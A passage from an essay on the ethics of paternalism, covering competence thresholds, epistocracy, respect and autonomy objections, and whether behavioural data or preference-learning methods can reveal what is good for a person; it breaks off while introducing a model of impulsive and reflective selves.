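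Knowing what suits most people may not be enough to decide whether to impose it. Manski and Sheshinski summarise a result that Manski published in 1997. Suppose a government knows that treatment A works for 60 per cent of people and treatment B for 50 per cent. Imposing A will succeed for 60 per cent of people, while letting them choose could succeed for anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent. Both treatments must work for at least 10 per cent of people, since 60 and 50 add up to 110. If both work for exactly 10 per cent, everyone has at least one treatment that works. Everyone then does well if they all choose correctly, but only that 10 per cent do well if they all choose as badly as possible.

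To narrow that range, the government would have to find out how well people choose for themselves (the model's p), which it can't learn from statistics about the treatments. Doctors face a similar problem with clinical guidelines. The panel that writes a guideline may know the research better, but the doctor can see things about the patient that the guideline leaves out. Letting the doctor decide would be better if both reasoned perfectly, but following the guideline may be better if doctors misuse what they see.

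Manski and Sheshinski show that allowing people more options the better they reason isn't always the best policy. In one of their numerical examples, the best set of options to leave open doesn't expand steadily as people become more rational. They conclude that planners rarely have the knowledge that optimal paternalism requires, and that economists should treat planners as imperfect reasoners too.

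### Estlund's competence gap

The model implies that Tina may overrule Ursula if Ursula is a very good judge of universities but not if she is a fairly good one, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. Suppose Ursula picks the better university 85 per cent of the time and Tina 95 per cent. Tina's lead is still ten points, but they disagree less often than before, and Tina is right in 77 per cent of their disagreements. The expected gain from overruling Ursula is then about 5.4, slightly more than the loss of 5 from doing so.

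The philosopher David Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, suggests a condition that blocks this result. He thinks people have a right against paternalism, with an exception, the "competence gap proviso". Under this proviso, interfering is sometimes justified when a person falls below some threshold of competence and interfering would avoid serious error to a sufficient degree. A gap alone is not enough, so nobody may interfere with a quite competent person merely "on the ground that the interfering agent is even better".

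A four-year-old about to run into the road meets both parts of the proviso. Ursula doesn't meet the first, so it doesn't matter how much better Tina knows. An adult with severe dementia may meet the first part, but a guardian who manages money just as badly would fail the second.

Estlund doesn't say where the threshold lies, and the example of children shows only that there is one. Arneson's complaint about voluntariness also applies to any sharp line here, since two people who are almost alike will get very different treatment. We could keep the model but make overruling someone harder to justify the more competent they are. That would remove the sharp line, but officials would have to measure how competent each person is, which Carter thinks is disrespectful. With a low threshold, by contrast, they could presume that nearly every adult passes.

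Seatbelt laws are a harder case for the proviso. Most drivers are competent adults by ordinary standards, yet few people think the law wrongs them. Perhaps most of us fall below the threshold in decisions about small risks of terrible injuries. If so, the same person can be above it for some decisions and below it for others, and the proviso permits rather more paternalism than the example of children suggests. Alternatively, the proviso may not be the only exception, and a large enough benefit may justify a small enough burden on anybody.

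### Must paternalists also restrict the vote?

If incompetence can justify taking a decision away from someone, it might also justify taking away their vote. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Consistent Paternalists Should Back Restrictions on Voters, Too* sets out an argument by the philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that paternalists have to take this possibility seriously. Paternalists defend taxes on soda and bans on cigarettes by pointing to consumers' ignorance and bias, but voters are probably more ignorant and biased. Smokers suffer most of the harm from smoking, whereas a single vote almost never changes an election result, so voters have little reason to inform themselves or to resist their prejudices. Paternalists should therefore accept either less interference with consumers or more with voters, though Brennan and Freiman do not say which.

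Interfering with voters could mean epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the United States already has something like it in some areas of policy. Children can't vote, immigrants who want to become citizens must pass a civics test that most native-born Americans would fail, and the Federal Reserve sets interest rates without asking voters.

The comparison with cigarettes is weaker than it looks. If voters are careless because one vote changes nothing, then taking away a person's vote does that person no good. Voters would benefit only if the government restricted many of them at once, and almost all of each voter's benefit would come from the restrictions on the others. That makes epistocracy look more like a speed limit than a seatbelt law. A defender could reply that people can harm themselves jointly, and that a rule binding all of them may be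 the only way to protect each. But the rule would also bind voters who were not making the mistake.

The best reply to Brennan and Freiman uses Estlund's distinction between two kinds of legal power. Under "symmetrical subjection", nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. A seatbelt law that citizens pass by equal votes interferes with everyone's choices but keeps this symmetry, because a driver who hates the law had as much say in it as anyone. Epistocracy breaks the symmetry by giving some people more power to make the laws that bind everyone else. Someone can therefore accept paternalistic laws without making an exception to a right against unequal political power.

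Estlund doesn't think this settles the matter, because paternalists still have to show that the right to equal power is harder to override than the right against paternalism. It might be easier to override, since voting helps to impose laws on other people, while smoking mainly affects the smoker. The claim to vote badly without interference therefore seems weaker. Kolodny's objection to social hierarchy is one defence of equal votes. Estlund replies that any such defence has to explain why avoiding hierarchy is worth giving up the better and more just laws that a more knowledgeable electorate might pass.

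Epistocrats also don't have to claim that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. According to Econlib, Estlund has accused them of the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of treating expertise as sufficient reason to hold power over others. Brennan's case relies on the claim that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. This claim has the same form as Estlund's proviso because it starts from people below a threshold. In The Volokh Conspiracy, the question is why a country that bars children from voting because they are ignorant and immature should let equally ignorant and immature adults vote.

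One answer is that no available test would pick out the people who vote well. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare knowledgeable voters with people who take statins. The drugs lower each patient's risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still be at higher risk than people who don't, because being at high risk is why they take them. Similarly, political knowledge may improve everyone's voting while the people who have it vote worse on average. They might, for example, have picked it up in wealthy circles, along with attitudes that lead them to vote for the wrong things. Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect a tested electorate to make better decisions, but not that equal suffrage produces better ones. Their argument generalises the demographic objection to epistocracy. Brennan had already answered one version of that objection,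 that epistocracy would help the advantaged and harm the disadvantaged. His *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy escape this version altogether, and that against the others it relies on questionable empirical assumptions.

Selecting interveners for their knowledge is a problem for ordinary paternalism too. A ministry that hires people who know about nutrition may also get people with similar incomes and tastes, and interveners tend to impose their own preferences.

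Knowledgeable rulers may also have different interests from the people they rule. One of Brennan's proposals keeps universal suffrage but lets a council, chosen for its competence, veto laws it judges incompetent. Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, objects that this would make it harder for elites to promise credibly to share their wealth. They can make that offer when they face a threat of revolution, but the poor have no reason to believe it unless the elites also give up the power to go back on it. Universal suffrage makes the offer believable because it is hard to reverse. The veto would give some of that power back to a body whose preferences differ from those of the typical voter. Goldstein leaves open how large the effect would be, but a council could understand a tax bill better than the voters do and still veto it because its members would have to pay the tax.

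## If the intervener does know better, what could still be wrong?

Suppose the friend who hides the cigarettes knows what smoking does and what this smoker cares about, correctly predicts that tonight's resolution will fail, and has nothing to gain. There may still be something wrong with hiding the packet. In the example of the two universities, Tina knew better than Ursula but had to hold back, because overruling Ursula would have made Ursula worse off by 5. That number was arbitrary, and the example didn't explain what is bad about overruling someone. It may be disrespectful. The smoker's refusal may rule out the smoker's own welfare as a reason for interfering. The friend may be intruding on the smoker's agency, or may have no standing to decide.

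### Is a justified low opinion an insult?

Shiffrin and Quong both define paternalism partly by an unflattering judgment of the person, and both think that acting on this judgment treats the person as an inferior. On Turner's account of Quong's argument, anyone who acts on such a judgment either denies the other person's equal moral status or diminishes it. Doing either is wrong, so Quong concludes that paternalism is presumptively wrong. He adds that the wrong remains even when a policy's benefits outweigh it and make the policy right overall.

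In *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, Enoch (2016) asks what could be morally objectionable about such a judgment if it is true and the evidence supports it. The friend has watched four of the smoker's resolutions fail and expects the fifth to fail too, as would anyone who had been paying attention. Evidentialists hold that only evidence bears on what we ought to believe, so on their view the smoker's hurt feelings can't make it wrong for the friend to expect another failure.

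A defender of Quong could reject evidentialism. Some philosophers think we need more evidence for a belief when more depends on it. A diner can take a waiter's word that the soup contains no nuts, but one with a severe allergy should ask the cook. Perhaps we also need more evidence before thinking badly of someone. Enoch argues that such replies fail. Even if one succeeded, the intervener would only need better evidence, which a friend of twenty years may have.

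The judgment may also be less damning than it sounds. Turner quotes the philosopher Peter de Marneffe, who points out that errors about one's own good are normal. Thinking someone is wrong about one decision implies only that their reasoning is imperfect, as everybody's is. This reply fits a single bad decision better than a settled view that someone has no willpower. But people hold such views about themselves too, like the smoker who expects to be smoking again by lunch. Groll used to think that a disrespectful motive was what made paternalism wrong, but in *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) he writes that de Marneffe and Enoch have more or less convinced him otherwise.

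Turner objects that having a low opinion of someone's abilities need not mean denying them equal status. A choirmaster can think all the singers matter equally without giving each of them a solo. If equal status meant equal ability, a low opinion of someone's willpower might well deny it, but nobody thinks people are equal in ability. Quong might mean instead that we must treat people *as if* their abilities were equal, but Turner finds it hard to believe that equality could require such an obvious fiction.

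Turner does see a danger to people's *social* status, which depends on what others think of them. Suppose a shopkeeper refuses, in front of a queue, to sell cigarettes to a man because his wife has phoned ahead to ask for this. Everyone in the queue may now think less of him, whether or not his wife was right. Nobody learns anything about a particular customer from a cigarette tax. Turner argues that paternalism by the state is easier to justify than paternalism between individuals, because impersonal rules carry less stigma and avoid an unhealthy dynamic between the intervener and the person, provided officials don't convey that they think themselves better than the people they regulate. Quong disagrees and thinks general rules are disrespectful because they ignore differences between people, which would make paternalism by the state harder to justify.

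Impersonal rules are also less accurate. A minimum pension age binds even the worker who has good reasons to stop early, because it applies whatever a person's reasons are. Turner's defence therefore suits a state that knows better about people in general. It is less useful to the friend, who knows better about one smoker and can act on that knowledge only by intervening personally.

Enoch's challenge is about beliefs, so it doesn't answer Cornell, who objects to what a paternalistic act expresses. A true remark can still be an insult, as when a host tells a guest that he is the dullest person at the table. But interveners can often soften what they express. On the fishing trip, for example, the friend who removed the cigarettes went without them too. And if the friend is right, the insult seems to matter less than ten more years of life.

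### A will that silences other reasons

Even if there is nothing wrong with the friend believing that the smoker will fail, it may be wrong to act on that belief. Enoch himself holds this view. In the earlier case, a man won't lend a friend £50 because he fears the friend will spend it on heroin. Enoch sees nothing wrong with the fear, but thinks the man is wrong to act on it and ignore the friend, who asks what business it is of his. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (Van Oosterum 2024) explains this view with Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason. The friend's autonomy gives the man a reason not to act for the friend's good, even though that good is real.

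Groll makes a similar claim about a patient's will. He imagines a doctor who treats a patient's wish not to have an operation as one factor in working out what would be good for the patient. If she puts the benefit of operating at 4 and the distress of an unwanted operation at 5, she won't operate. But the patient could still be annoyed with her, because she would operate if a new technique raised the benefit to 6. For her, the refusal *outweighs* the benefit. Groll thinks a competent patient's refusal should *silence* the benefit, so that the doctor no longer has to ask how large it is. He calls such a will "structurally decisive". A doctor can accept this and still believe the operation would do the patient good.

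Exclusion usually protects people from bad judgment. In one of Raz's examples, a banker named Ann is so tired that she has reason not to act on her own assessment of a deal. The smoker who sticks to the pharmacist's schedule of nicotine patches also does better by not reconsidering each dose. Enoch and Groll, by contrast, want a rested, well-informed doctor to set aside a correct judgment, even though the patient's health will suffer. They can't defend this by its results, the way Raz defends following the pharmacist, so they have to hold that a person's will matters for some reason other than that people choose well.

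Van Oosterum objects that exclusion forbids too much, using a case adapted from Richard Arneson. Tom is unreasonably upset because he has lost a job he wanted, or because someone else has adopted the shelter rabbit he had hoped to take home. He decides to kill himself. He is competent and not mentally ill, and he knows that he will probably change his mind later, but he has no interest in waiting. Van Oosterum thinks we may stop him. But if Tom's will excludes his welfare as a reason, no amount of welfare can justify stopping him, because an exclusionary reason isn't weighed against the reasons it excludes.

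Neither Enoch nor Groll thinks paternalism is always wrong, so they need to allow exceptions. They could say that a person's will usually overrides concern for their welfare, but may not when enough is at stake. Van Oosterum replies that the will is then just one more consideration to be weighed, and the idea of exclusion adds nothing.

They could instead limit *what* the will excludes. In another of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the son's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience, but it doesn't exclude justice to other people. Van Oosterum tries several ways of limiting exclusion in paternalism and finds each of them arbitrary or unconvincing:

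- Making an exception for suicide looks like a device for getting Tom's case right.
- Making an exception for very large harms invites the question of why death should count and excruciating pain should not.
- Protecting only informed desires doesn't help, because Tom's desire is informed.

These problems make the limit hard to draw, but there may still be one. If someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, the promise excludes comfort as a reason to stay in bed, but it doesn't forbid stopping to help the victim of a car accident. Nobody can say exactly how bad the injuries must be to justify missing lunch, yet few people conclude that a promise is merely one more consideration to weigh against comfort.

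A soft paternalist might say that we can stop Tom without settling any of this, by holding him until tomorrow to find out whether he means it. But Begon reports Arneson's observation that a person's settled values can include a liking for impulsive decisions and a dislike of careful thought. If Tom has such values, even the delay overrules them.

Van Oosterum instead proposes weighing welfare against autonomy directly, taking account of "modifiers", which are facts that strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves. For example, being the only person nearby strengthens someone's reason to help a stranger in trouble. In Tom's case, the amount of good life he may have ahead of him strengthens the reason to stop him. The reason to leave him alone is weaker than usual because the decision doesn't seem very significant even to Tom. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion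 is expressing a religious belief, so the reason to respect the refusal is much stronger. On this view, paternalism is wrong when a reason to hold back is stronger than the welfare reason for intervening.

This gives plausible answers in both cases, but the intervener now also has to judge how much a particular exercise of autonomy is worth. Van Oosterum accepts that some exercises are worth more than others. The smoker could object that he doesn't want his friend to make that kind of judgment about him. This objection is weaker when the intervener relies on the person's own view of how much the choice matters, as van Oosterum does with Tom.

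### Taking over someone's reasoning

Cholbi objects to paternalism because the intervener takes over part of another person's reasoning. In his example, a recovered alcoholic could hide a pub invitation from an adult child who has chosen not to drink, exaggerate the dangers of drinking, or keep the child from ever thinking of alcohol as an option. Cholbi finds hiding the invitation the least objectionable and keeping alcohol out of the child's mind the most. The options a person takes seriously limit what they can choose, and what they choose determines what they then try to do, so an intervener who controls the first stage also controls the later ones. Cholbi says that paternalists "colonize" other people's identities, because they try for a moment to be the other person. The earlier the stage they interfere with, the larger the benefit they need to justify it. If several methods would work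 equally well, they should normally choose the one that takes over the least of the person's reasoning.

The ranking covers only how objectionable a method is *as paternalism*. Tying people to a chair to keep them from a dessert may be worse overall than falsely telling them it tastes bad, because it uses force. Cholbi would still call the lie worse as paternalism, because it interferes with their decision, while tying them up interferes only with carrying it out.

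Cholbi considers the objection that someone who reasons badly loses little when a better reasoner takes over. He replies that the ability to reason always includes the possibility of error, so respect for it can't depend on its working perfectly. Respecting people's reasoning means not interfering in what belongs to them, even when there is evidence that they are reasoning badly. Cholbi compares this with a judge's duty to set aside hearsay and evidence obtained by coercion. Hearsay is the weaker comparison, because courts distrust it partly for being unreliable. But if the police find a stolen painting by beating a suspect, a judge may have to ignore the painting even though it is good evidence of theft.

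Cholbi's objection applies even if the intervener knows better, as long as the person has a minimum level of rational ability. Below that level, he thinks protecting or restoring the person's reasoning matters more than not interfering with it. Above it, a large enough benefit can still justify interfering.

In *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, Van Oosterum challenges Cholbi's ranking. Suppose the recovered alcoholic parent does nothing to keep alcohol out of the child's mind, and the child starts to drink and has liver failure and depression fifty years later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological connection, which comes in degrees, is what matters in our concern for our own future. After fifty years the connection may be weak, so harming one's later self may be much like harming somebody else. Most people would let the parent interfere to protect somebody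 else. Van Oosterum concludes that interfering to protect the child's later self would not be wrong either, even by the method that Cholbi ranks worst.

One could reply that the child owns all their later selves and may decide for them. Van Oosterum asks which self is the owner, since people always choose at some particular time. But somebody has to decide how the future seventy-year-old will live, and the twenty-year-old seems to have a better claim than the parent because the twenty-year-old will have to live that life.

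The argument weakens the twenty-year-old's claim to *know* best, since people are often wrong about how they will feel later, as the students in the residence lottery were. But it may also prove too much. Careers, diets and savings all affect a person's later self, so if harming that self counts as harming someone else, Mill's principle protects little beyond choices whose harm comes soon, such as drinking enough to be hungover the next day. And a parent who interferes to protect what is practically another person is no longer a clear example of a paternalist.

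Van Oosterum's other counterexample is a Jehovah's Witness who receives an unwanted transfusion that isn't needed to save their life. A hypnotist could either block all thought of transfusions or paralyse the patient so that they can't escape. Blocking the thought is worse on Cholbi's ranking, but van Oosterum finds the paralysis more repellent. Cholbi could answer that the paralysis, like the rope, is horrifying for reasons unconnected with paternalism. Both counterexamples challenge Cholbi's view of which ways of taking over someone's reasoning are worst, but neither shows that taking it over is harmless.

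### "What makes you boss?"

A surgeon may be right that a stranger on the bus needs an operation, but still can't operate without the stranger's consent. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, says that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not the doctor's expertise. He applies the same reasoning to politics, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but says it doesn't follow that they should rule.

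In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that the question can sometimes be answered satisfactorily. The surgeon can ask for consent, and a bystander who grabs Mill's walker at the unsafe bridge can point out that there was no time to ask. In both cases the intervener's knowledge helps to justify what they do, but it doesn't give them a right to act on its own.

In politics, Estlund thinks this connection has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes crazy or vicious views but includes many that are merely mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, a government must not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because some non-Catholic views are qualified even if they are false. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately knows that a prisoner is innocent must not release him, because the verdict came from a proper procedure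 that tends to get things right.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies to Estlund that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also finds Estlund's appeal to general acceptability close to circular. Caplan seems right that numbers alone are a poor answer, but Estlund's jury doesn't rely on numbers. Its verdict has force because the trial is a reasonably reliable procedure that people can accept without having to trust one self-appointed expert.

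The same argument protects the smoker as long as he can reasonably doubt that his friend knows better, even if the friend is in fact right. Now suppose the smoker agrees that his friend is the better judge of whether he should smoke, just as Ursula may admit that Tina is better at choosing universities. The smoker can still sensibly say, "It's my life," and Estlund's appeal to reasonable doubt doesn't explain why.

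### A right to control one's own good

LSE philosopher Jonathan Parry's explanation, as the university summarises it, is that the smoker has a right to control how others use his good, much like his rights over his body and property. An owner can lend a car or refuse to, and a patient's consent makes it permissible for a surgeon to do what would otherwise be an assault. Van Oosterum explains that using someone's good means justifying an act by saying that it benefits that person. Parry said in a 2024 talk that when we reject a beneficial intervention, others may not appeal to its benefits to justify it.

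Suppose the smoker tells his friend to leave the cigarettes alone. The friend can still ask him to smoke outside, because the smoke harms the friend too. But the friend can no longer justify hiding the packet by saying it's for the smoker's own good, just as someone who takes a car after its owner has refused to lend it can't justify this by saying the car was useful.

Groll defends a closely related right. He proposes that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorise someone else to do so. In his example, Fatima loves loud concerts and may lose her hearing within a year if she doesn't wear earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she will miss a concert. This violates her property rights, but Groll then changes the example so that Fatima needs to borrow Rob's car and Rob hides his own keys. Rob still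 seems to be acting paternalistically, and Groll thinks he still wrongs her, because he violates the proposed right in both cases.

Such a right might seem to forbid presents and surprise parties. Groll answers that we normally have good reason to think the other person would welcome them, which amounts to implicit permission. Couples also give each other wide permission to look after one another. But if someone has always said they would hate a surprise party, objecting to one seems reasonable.

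The right Groll describes depends on the intervener's motive, while the one Parry describes seems to depend on how the intervener could justify the act. Suppose Rob hides his keys purely for Fatima's sake, although he also needs the car for work. He wrongs her on Groll's view but may not on Parry's, because his need for the car gives him a justification that doesn't appeal to her good.

Van Oosterum, criticising an unpublished draft of Parry's view, argues that if Tom competently refuses help, he removes the only justification anyone has for stopping him. Parry might answer that stopping Tom wrongs him but is still the right thing to do, just as it can be right to break a promise in order to help an accident victim. But the promise is broken for the good of a third person, whereas the only thing that could justify wronging Tom is his own good, and he has forbidden others to use that as a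 justification.

Parry suggested to van Oosterum that his view could be read another way. Using Tom's good without permission may be a kind of trespass against Tom, even though the benefit keeps its force as a reason. Van Oosterum doubts that the view would then differ much from other forms of antipaternalism. But this reading seems better, because property rights work the same way. Suppose a man has told his neighbour never to touch his ladder, and the neighbour takes it to get him down from a burning roof. The neighbour has used the ladder without permission, but the rescue justifies it. The view would also remain distinctive on this reading, since it explains what Rob does wrong when he hides his own keys.

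Van Oosterum also finds it mysterious that reasons could belong to anyone. The fact that quitting would benefit the smoker is about him, but that doesn't obviously make it his. Parry may not need reasons to belong to people, since we already let people control what others do with some facts about them. A diagnosis, for example, is only a fact about a patient, but the patient can forbid the doctor to tell anyone else.

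It is harder to say why people should have this right. Groll mentions that it might protect some important interest, or it might follow from our status as rational beings who set our own ends. If people have the right only because they usually manage their own welfare best, it loses its purpose when someone else would manage their welfare better. The right still holds in those cases if people have an interest in being in control, whatever the results, or if it doesn't depend on their interests at all.

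### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can accept that all four objections describe harms. Insults hurt people, and doctors who treat refusals as negotiable will sometimes operate when they shouldn't. People who never make their own decisions may get worse at making them, and letting anyone who claims to know best take charge would cause endless quarrels. But for a consequentialist, each of these matters only as much as the harm it does, so an intervener who has counted all the harm and still expects a better result should go ahead.

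Suppose the friend secretly replaces the smoker's cigarettes with ones that contain less and less nicotine. The smoker gradually loses interest, believes he has quit by himself, and is proud of it. He lives ten years longer and enjoys those years by his own standards. Neither he nor anyone else ever finds out, and the friend never tries anything similar again.

A consequentialist would not object to this. The friend's low opinion of the smoker's willpower was accurate, so Enoch's challenge defeats the charge that the opinion itself was an insult. Mill's argument about the odds doesn't apply, because the friend did know better. Estlund's appeal to reasonable doubt counts against the friend only if the smoker would have disputed the friend's judgment. Groll, Cholbi and Parry can object whether or not he would have. The friend ignored the smoker's will, took over his attempt to quit, and used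 his good as a reason to intervene without asking him, and none of these objections requires the friend to have been mistaken.

Many people would probably feel that the friend had wronged the smoker. A consequentialist can explain this feeling away by saying that friends who meddle in secret usually do harm, so we have learned to disapprove of them, and we still do so in an imaginary case where no harm follows. But a homeowner may also be angry if a neighbour copies the house key, lets himself in while the owner is at work, mends the boiler and leaves. The consequentialist has to explain away that anger too. If the owner is right to be angry, it is hard to see why the smoker should have less to complain about.

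Tom's case raises a problem for the other side. Anyone who thinks we may stop him has given his welfare some weight against his wishes, and a consequentialist will ask why it shouldn't always have weight. Pope similarly argues that some supposedly non-consequentialist defenses of hard paternalism work only because they implicitly rely on its benefits. But a benefit can matter without being the only thing that matters. An accident can justify missing lunch with a friend even though a slightly better lunch elsewhere wouldn't.

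Groll doesn't claim that the right he defends is absolute, so he allows that the friend may have been right to swap the cigarettes if ten more years of life are a large enough benefit. On Groll's view, the swap would still have violated the smoker's right, so the friend would presumably owe him an explanation, and perhaps an apology. A consequentialist would tell the friend to keep quiet if the truth would only upset the smoker.

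## Can a record of behaviour show what is good for a person?

The friend who hid the cigarettes got to know the smoker by talking to him as well as watching him. A company that runs an app mostly just watches, though much more closely. It holds behavioural data, which is a record of what people did, such as their clicks, purchases, movements and messages. With enough of this data, the company might train a system that seems to identify what is good for a person better than any friend can, and perhaps better than the person can.

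Suppose that Nora opens a video feed 20 times a day. To conclude that the feed is good for her, an observer has to make two inferences. The first is that she prefers the feed to whatever else she could be doing, because she keeps opening it. The second is that she is better off, because she is getting what she prefers. The first inference fails if Nora has a compulsion that she would love to lose, and the second fails if she sincerely prefers something that harms her.

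### When preferring means choosing

The economic theory of revealed preference defines a person's preferences by their choices. The economist Bernheim explains that if someone's choices are consistent, then "x is revealed preferred to y" is equivalent to the observation that they choose x, and not y, when offered the two. Consistency means, roughly, that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this with older theories of utility, in which preferences explained choices. For example, someone might choose a thing because they preferred whatever gave them more pleasure. In revealed preference theory, a preference ordering is only a formal description of the person's choices.

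If preferring the feed to a book simply means choosing the feed, Nora cannot choose the feed while preferring the book, so the theory leaves no room for mistakes. An observer who relies on the theory alone could watch her for fifty years and find at most that her choices were inconsistent, not that she chose badly. Suppose Nora sets herself a limit of 30 minutes every morning and overrides it every night. Her choices seem to conflict, but the theory doesn't settle whether the override is a lapse or the limit was too strict. An economist could even deny that there is a conflict, since setting a limit at breakfast and keeping to it at midnight are different choices.

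Many economists now accept that people make mistakes. Köszegi and Rabin write in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that people often do things they would not do if they could fully assess the consequences. But they argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) that choices alone could not reveal which situations make people better off even if everyone were perfectly rational and the data were unlimited.

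A record of behaviour may not show what is good for a person, partly because people choose within their situation much more often than they choose the situation itself. Suppose Nora's friends have stopped phoning one another and now share videos instead. Opening the feed may then be the best thing she can do, and her record will look like a series of good choices. It won't show whether she would be better off if her friends still phoned, because nobody ever offered her that option.

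A record of behaviour also leaves out most of what a person could have done. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. In the paper's model, a person's freedom consists of all the ways of living open to them. Two women might spend identical evenings on the feed, one because she has turned down a place in a choir and the other because the last bus leaves at six. Their records would match, but the first woman would have more freedom.

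### Four explanations of one habit

Computer scientists face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to work out people's goals from their behaviour. They represent the goals as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this field and its counterpart in economics. Researchers in both fields assume that people act to get the highest expected reward.

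The assumption that people's choices show what they want can work well. Rawat and Rust describe how Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Hardly anyone takes a slower route out of compulsion, so the routes people choose are a fair guide to the routes they want.

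If people may be irrational, the problem becomes much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. The reward function contains what the person wants, and a "planner" turns those wants into actions. All of the person's intelligence, biases and weaknesses belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and many different pairs can produce the same behaviour. Here are four explanations of Nora's record:

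- She enjoys the feed and is good at getting what she enjoys.
- She would like to open it three times a day, and a compulsion accounts for the other 17.
- She doesn't want anything, and her thumb just does this.
- She hates the feed, but she always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants.

With the details filled in, all four predict the same 20 visits at the same times. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goals can fit any behaviour, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the goals are. They assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly, so further watching would not help.

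Choosing the simplest explanation of Nora's behaviour probably wouldn't lead us to the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the absurd one about her thumb contains almost nothing else. The sensible one about compulsion also has to specify how strong the compulsion is, when it strikes, and why cooking videos set it off and football doesn't, so it is probably less simple. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds hardly any length, so simplicity also can't distinguish a woman who loves the feed from one who hates it and always fails to avoid it.

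Armstrong and Mindermann give informal arguments, not a proof, that sensible explanations are more complex, and the length of a program depends on the computer language. Nobody would believe the explanation about the thumb, but we might believe that a friend acts from enjoyment or from compulsion. Those two explanations are enough to make it hard to tell from the friend's behaviour what is good for them.

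Suppose Nora opens the feed whenever her enjoyment and the pull of the habit add up to more than zero. She might have an enjoyment of 3 and a pull of 0, or an enjoyment of −1 and a pull of 4. The total is 3 in both cases, so she behaves the same way. Experiments have the same weakness. If the company turns off notifications and her visits fall from 20 to 8, the 12 lost visits may have been compulsive, or she may now be missing videos she would have enjoyed. To tell which, the company must already know whether notifications affect the pull or the enjoyment.

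People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. They compare their result with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Under their result, a system could still know what Nora wants, but it would have to start with some view of what people are like.

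### Would more data help?

If enjoyment and compulsion would leave exactly the same records, collecting more of them won't help tell the two apart. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of this. Suppose a system should leave Nora's feed alone if she enjoys it and block it if she is compulsive. A system that uses these records and blocks the feed 70 per cent of the time will be right 70 per cent of the time if she is compulsive, but only 30 per cent if she isn't. Any system that relies only on these records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The paper adds that a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a justified assumption could distinguish the cases.

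Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, find a similar problem when people misjudge their own experiences. Suppose 40 per cent of the videos on a channel are good, but Nora remembers half of the bad ones as good. She will think that 70 per cent are good, and will choose exactly as an accurate viewer would on a channel where 70 per cent are. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed distortion like this one, no method based only on her choices can reliably do better than guessing. In their simulations, the methods they trained to spot biased users were right half the time, even after 800 choices.

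Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, may be easier to detect. An observer can test for it by making an option disappoint the user many times in a row. A biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing the option after an unbiased user would have given up. In the simulations, this test distinguished biased from unbiased users within 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could ever reveal this bias, and they show that the active test cannot detect some fixed distortions.

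They also warn that forcing 16 failures in a row on a real person would be far too disruptive, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. Mill's bystander could ask the walker what he knew about the bridge, but a company that secretly spoiled Nora's feed to test her for bias would already be interfering with her without her consent. Even if it found a bias, it would know only that she is slow to learn from bad videos, and could not infer that she should watch fewer good ones.

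A record of behaviour is also harder to interpret when the person is still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's choices get close to the best available on average, the observer can identify the favourite genre by copying the viewer's latest choices. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find out how *much* more the viewer likes thrillers than comedies. An intervener often needs to know how much, as Tina did when she had to compare a gain of 10 for Ursula with a loss of 5.

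The observer can recover the amounts by also assuming a particular formula that links how much people like something to how often they choose it. But both versions assume that the viewer is getting better at choosing, which is in doubt when someone opens the feed more often every month.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could produce bad feeds even if it cared only about its users rather than profit. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest hopes that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

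In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The model has four quantities:

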